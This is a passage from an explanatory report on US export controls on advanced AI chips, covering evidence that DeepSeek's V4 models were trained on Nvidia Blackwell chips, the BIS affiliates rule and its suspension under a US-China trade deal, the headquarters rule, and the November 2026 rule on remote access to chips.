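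The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters described the statement as US government confirmation, but we don't know its basis, so we cannot tell whether it was independent of the sources behind the December story. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy said Beijing opposed "expansive use of export controls" and the politicization of trade, without confirming or denying the allegation.

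### A fingerprint in V4's weights

The first public technical evidence came on November 12, 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Will DePue, who published it, is a former OpenAI employee, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026). The analysis uses only the models' weights, the learned parameters that DeepSeek lets anyone download.

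Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The layout of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue recovered those traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced them.

V3 matched Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800, H100 and H200. The method cannot distinguish between those three, so it does not settle whether V3's chips were really H800s. Both V4 models matched the Blackwell generation. The smaller, V4-Flash, matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and the larger, V4-Pro, matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152.

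Chance is a poor explanation for these matches. The best accidental match in a search of that size should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from random variation), but the strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that DePue linked to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For V4-Flash, DePue reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips and ruled out the only known alternative, specially configured AMD hardware. For V4-Pro, the AMD explanation remains possible but very unlikely.

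The fingerprint comes from the chips that created the model's starting numbers, and DeepSeek could in principle have moved the model to other chips for training. It would be strange to prepare a model on Blackwells and then train it on slower chips, unless DeepSeek had only a few Blackwells. The analysis is therefore very strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to some Blackwells and somewhat weaker evidence that it had thousands.

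V4's size also does not show whether DeepSeek trained it on banned chips. The table applies the earlier rule of thumb to the parameter and token counts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to estimate how long pre-training would have taken on the V3 cluster, at the speed DeepSeek achieved when training V3.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Time on 2,048 H800s | Fingerprint |
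|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 54 days | Hopper |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 41 days | B200 or B300 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 160 days | GB200 or GB300 |

DeepSeek could have trained both V4 models on its old chips in under seven months, so the models' existence doesn't prove that it had Blackwells. Blackwells would have made the work faster and left more time for experiments.

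DePue estimates that DeepSeek would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months to train V4-Pro on them, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. At the report's price of about $70,000 per chip, 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells would be worth $140 million to $175 million, about as much as all the chips in Alan Hsu's smuggling case.

### Where were the Blackwells?

DePue says the analysis does not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls. The location matters most, because if the chips were in Inner Mongolia, someone almost certainly broke US law, though possibly a supplier rather than DeepSeek. If they were outside China, DeepSeek may have rented them, and whether that was legal depends on rules about remote access and ownership, which the next section covers.

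There was a lawful or arguably lawful route to the chips. US officials worried that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms acquire Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). BIS did not tighten its rules on chip sales to third-party data centers abroad until November 2026 (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), seven months after V4 came out.

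V4-Pro is somewhat more likely than V4-Flash to have been trained in a data center outside China, judging by the type of server each model's fingerprint fits. The Information's sources said smugglers preferred servers with eight processors because they are easier to move secretly than the GB200 rack system, which holds 72. V4-Flash's fingerprint fits the eight-processor servers, while V4-Pro's fits the racks, and 2,000 to 2,500 chips would fill about 28 to 35 of them. However, a preference among smugglers is weak evidence about any one buyer.

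Business records could be much more conclusive. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce investigators relied on Nvidia's sales records and an in-person inspection, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In DeepSeek's case, serial numbers could connect Nvidia's sales to a particular data center. Rental contracts and usage logs from the months before April 2026 could show who used the machines there. DeepSeek's training logs would show whether it initialized and trained V4 on the same chips.

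Prosecutors are already seeking some evidence of this kind. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in criminal smuggling investigations, according to an unnamed source in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). It is not public whether any of those investigations concerns DeepSeek. Nvidia's records would help less with chips that changed hands several times, and US agents would need Beijing's permission to inspect a site in Inner Mongolia.

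### US action against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is not a defendant in any of the smuggling cases described above, and it is not on the Entity List. A committee of several US departments approved it for listing in 2025, two people told Reuters, but the Commerce Department had not published the decision as of June 2026. The listings of more than 100 other companies were also pending, as the administration tried to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

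China's Foreign Ministry responded to the news by accusing Washington of abusing the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). BIS began adding companies again in November, but DeepSeek is not among the seven additions named in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

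Diplomacy is enough to explain the delay, so it is hard to read as a judgment on the evidence about chips. The committee apparently thought it had sufficient grounds to act, though Reuters did not specify them. Even a listing would not have proved smuggling, because the standard of evidence for one is low.

### The move to Huawei

DeepSeek is also preparing to depend less on Nvidia. It released software for Huawei's Ascend chips on September 30, 2026. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and will probably rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

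Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Chinese chipmakers have had much more success with it (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team started from a model DeepSeek had already trained, so its work gives no evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train it. Post-training can also be a tiny part of the total computation, and for V3 it took 0.2% of the GPU-hours.

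DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, researchers could check them too for signs of training on Nvidia chips.

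## Do the controls reach subsidiaries, and why was the 50% rule suspended?

US controls on advanced AI chips have covered the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. For most other US goods, the restrictions on a company on the Entity List do not apply to its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS has listed them too. The affiliates rule changed that for six weeks in late 2025, until the US suspended it under a trade deal with China.

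### The old standard

Until September 2025, a listing applied to the named company and to any part of it in the same country that was not "legally distinct". This included branches that traded under another name but excluded legally separate subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Sellers could supply that office without an Entity List license unless BIS had listed it separately or they had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

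BIS could add affiliates to the list one at a time, and often did. But a listed company could register a new firm abroad and start ordering before BIS found it.

### How the affiliates rule works

The rule took effect on September 29, 2025. It extends a listed company's restrictions to its branches in every foreign country, and to any foreign company in which restricted owners hold 50% or more. Restricted owners are those on the Entity List, on the Military End-User List, or under certain Treasury Department sanctions.

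BIS adds listed owners' stakes together. If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the firm is restricted. If the first company then sells down to 20%, the total falls to 45% and the automatic restriction ends, unless the buyer is also restricted. When the owners face different restrictions, the firm faces the strictest of them, even if the owner subject to it has the smaller stake.

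The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 50% of Company C, and C owns 50% of Company D, then both C and D are restricted, although the listed company's economic share of D is only 25%. If the listed company owned 49% of C, neither would be automatically restricted, even if C owned all of D. The test, which BIS copied from the Treasury, applies to each link in the chain, not to the final share.

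Exporters are responsible for checking who owns their customers. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out the size of the stake, or apply for a license if it can't. A significant minority stake or shared directors is a "red flag" that calls for further checks but does not automatically restrict the customer. Liability is strict, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing who owns the customer, and its ignorance affects only the size of the penalty.

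The rule does not count control without ownership. If a listed company held 49% of a firm and chose its directors, the firm would not be automatically restricted.

### Arguments over the rule

BIS mainly argues that companies can create affiliates faster than it can list them. Each listing needs a majority vote of an interagency committee and then a published rule. The affiliates rule covers a new subsidiary from the day a listed company acquires half of it. BIS said national security required this rule or a stricter one, and invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50%.

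The rule works less well against front companies that the listed company doesn't own. For example, there is no public evidence that Huawei owned half of Sophgo. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out that knowingly selling to a front for a listed company was already illegal. The affiliates rule mainly helps where the seller doesn't know, or can plausibly claim not to know, whom the buyer is acting for.

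Lawyers complain mainly about missing information. Before the rule, an exporter could compare a customer's name with a government list. Under the rule, it would need ownership records from many countries, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted that no screening tool has complete data. The firm argued that full compliance might not be feasible if BIS punished companies for affiliates that the best tools had missed.

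Anticipating this objection, BIS said that exporters should already be checking ownership under the Treasury's 50% rule, and that commercial services could help. This guidance covers how to check, but not what to do when ownership records don't exist. ArentFox Schiff asked how BIS would decide a license application if BIS could not determine the ownership either.

BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 more license applications a year. That figure probably understates the burden, since exporters must also investigate the many customers whose orders turn out not to need a license.

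Listing companies by name can also cause confusion. On the day BIS suspended the rule, it removed a Chinese subsidiary of the US electronics distributor Arrow and six aliases from the Entity List. BIS had recorded the aliases under a Hong Kong company with a similar name but no connection to Arrow, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025).

### The deal with China

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, China announced new export controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China Moves to Implement Commitments Under Trade Deal with U.S.*, the controls covered five more rare earths, processing equipment, lithium batteries and superhard materials. China also planned to require licenses for some foreign-made goods containing its materials, even in trace amounts. That would have given China a power over foreign factories much like the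 one the US uses against TSMC.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping reached a deal in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the American version:

- China would suspend the October 9 controls worldwide and issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users.
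- China would buy at least 12 million metric tons of US soybeans in the last two months of 2025, and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028.
- China would end its investigations of US chip companies.
- The US would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.
- The US would suspend the affiliates rule for one year from November 10, 2025.

Under the export-control terms, China suspended its October controls on November 7, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). The US suspended the 50% rule starting November 10, under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

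The United States suspended the 50% rule in return for China delaying its October controls, as the law firm Wiley describes in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*. It is hard to tell how far Beijing meant those controls as retaliation. BIS did not announce any finding that affiliates had become less dangerous, and said only that it would continue to evaluate US interests.

BIS had scheduled the 50% rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. On November 9, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China announced matching steps the same day. It extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls to January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and its suspension of export controls on 16 US organizations by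 two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

China has separately suspended its near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony products to the US. That suspension lasts slightly longer, until January 27, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026).

These short extensions give negotiators time to work on a longer trade deal. If they fail to reach one and BIS does nothing, the affiliates rule will probably return in its original form, because BIS has not yet acted on the public comments it received.

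### The headquarters rule

The trade deal did not suspend the headquarters rule. BIS introduced the rule on November 17, 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The rule depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent is based, so it can apply even if BIS has listed neither company.

| | Affiliates rule | Headquarters rule |
|---|---|---|
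| Buyers covered | Foreign firms in which restricted owners hold 50% or more | Firms based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent there |
| Goods covered | Whatever the owner's listing covers | Advanced AI chips and products containing them |
| Must BIS have listed an owner? | Yes, unless the owner is under certain Treasury sanctions | No |
| Companies inside the US | Not covered | Not covered |
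| Status in December 2026 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 | In force |

If a Chinese internet company is not on a US restricted-party list, the affiliates rule would not apply to its wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, but the subsidiary still needs a license for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Did Chinese subsidiaries buy Blackwells lawfully?

In June 2026, several outlets reported that Chinese companies might have bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia without licenses. A Reuters report in Taipei Times called this a "potential loophole". Stanciuc named Alibaba as one company that could have used it, but reported no specific purchase. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) said more definitely that subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia had obtained advanced chips, but named no buyers or quantities.

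The doubt arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a new part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether this requirement, which predated the rule, still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026).

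Two events put pressure on BIS to clear this up. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not given the required notice of its non-enforcement policy. Then, on May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, Tech Times reported. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance confirming that chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a license and had needed one all along.

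BIS's legal argument is fairly strong, because the agency had promised in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and the headquarters requirement was not new. Trade lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also saw the guidance as a clarification, while China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. Nvidia said its "sales and vetting process is correct", according to Blaze News' *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*.

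Some Trump administration officials privately disagreed with BIS and believed its policy had left a gap, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tech Times. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the chips through.

This dispute is partly about what counts as a gap. The license requirement probably stayed in force throughout, but for about a year many exporters could reasonably have doubted it. If BIS tried to punish an exporter for a sale in that period, the exporter could argue that the government's announcement had misled it.

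BIS was lenient about chips already delivered. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that, "until further notice from BIS", the guidance did not require data centers that had received unlicensed chips to stop using them. This spared companies that had bought in good faith, but it also let Chinese buyers keep using the chips they had. BIS was stricter about the scope of the license requirement, which applies to products containing restricted chips as well as to the chips themselves, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).

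### What the suspension changes for AI chips

Suspending the affiliates rule makes little difference to a Chinese company that wants to buy Blackwells through a foreign subsidiary, because the headquarters rule requires a license either way.

The suspension matters more for goods below the AI performance limits. The affiliates rule would have extended Huawei's special restrictions on buying foreign-made goods to companies in which it holds at least a 50% stake. SemiAnalysis believes that shell companies order Huawei's networking chips. If Huawei held at least half of each company, the rule would have restricted their orders automatically, even if the chips were too weak to count as AI chips.

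The suspension of the affiliates rule can also matter when the listed owner is not Chinese. While the rule is suspended, the listing of Singapore's Megaspeed does not automatically restrict a separate subsidiary. The headquarters rule covers that subsidiary only if its ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country.

### Chinese-owned companies inside the United States

Neither rule covers sales within the US, because they are not exports. In November 2026, CBS News reported that Nvidia chips had reached Chinese-owned companies based in the US. Some of those companies then leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

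The original purchases may have been lawful, but shipping the chips abroad is an export and would need a license if the foreign customer had a Chinese parent. Before November 19, 2026, a sale to an independent Malaysian or Indonesian company generally would not need one.

The Wall Street Journal described a similar chain earlier. It traced 32 Nvidia GB200 server racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, from the Silicon Valley server maker Aivres through an Indonesian firm to a Chinese AI company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China*. Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. The affiliates rule would not have stopped Nvidia's sale, because Aivres is in the US and Inspur's stake is under 50%.

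### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time in a foreign data center and sending its data and instructions over the internet. The headquarters rule does not clearly cover this, because the buyer of the chips may be a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. According to BIS (2026), the November 2026 rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

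Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so each chip has a TPP of about

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832,

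and 12 million ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips. For the newer B200, rated at about 4,500 trillion operations per second, the same calculation gives about 333.

This is well below what DeepSeek used for V3. Its 2,048 H800s, which compute as fast as H100s, had a combined TPP of about 32 million. But at the speed DeepSeek reported, 757 H100s could still complete V3's pre-training in about 147 days instead of 54. V4-Pro would take about 14 months, long enough to put a company well behind its competitors.

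According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and work as one system. A company that rents just under the limit at each of several sites could therefore still exceed it. To train one large model across those sites, the company would probably have to link them. It could more easily run separate experiments, or serve different customers, from unlinked sites.

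The rule also covers later changes. A data center that bought chips for European customers needs a license before it switches more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers. Centers already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue the service, or "face future export restrictions".

What was lawful before November is still in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". If the Blackwells behind DeepSeek's V4 were outside China, a DeepSeek subsidiary that bought them would have needed a license, on BIS's reading of the headquarters rule. If DeepSeek instead rented them there from an independent data center, it has a much better argument that nobody broke the law.

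The November rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the US. An unlicensed shipment to most buyers in those countries is now a violation in itself, so the government no longer has to show, as in the smuggling cases, that the exporter knew the chips would be sent on to China.
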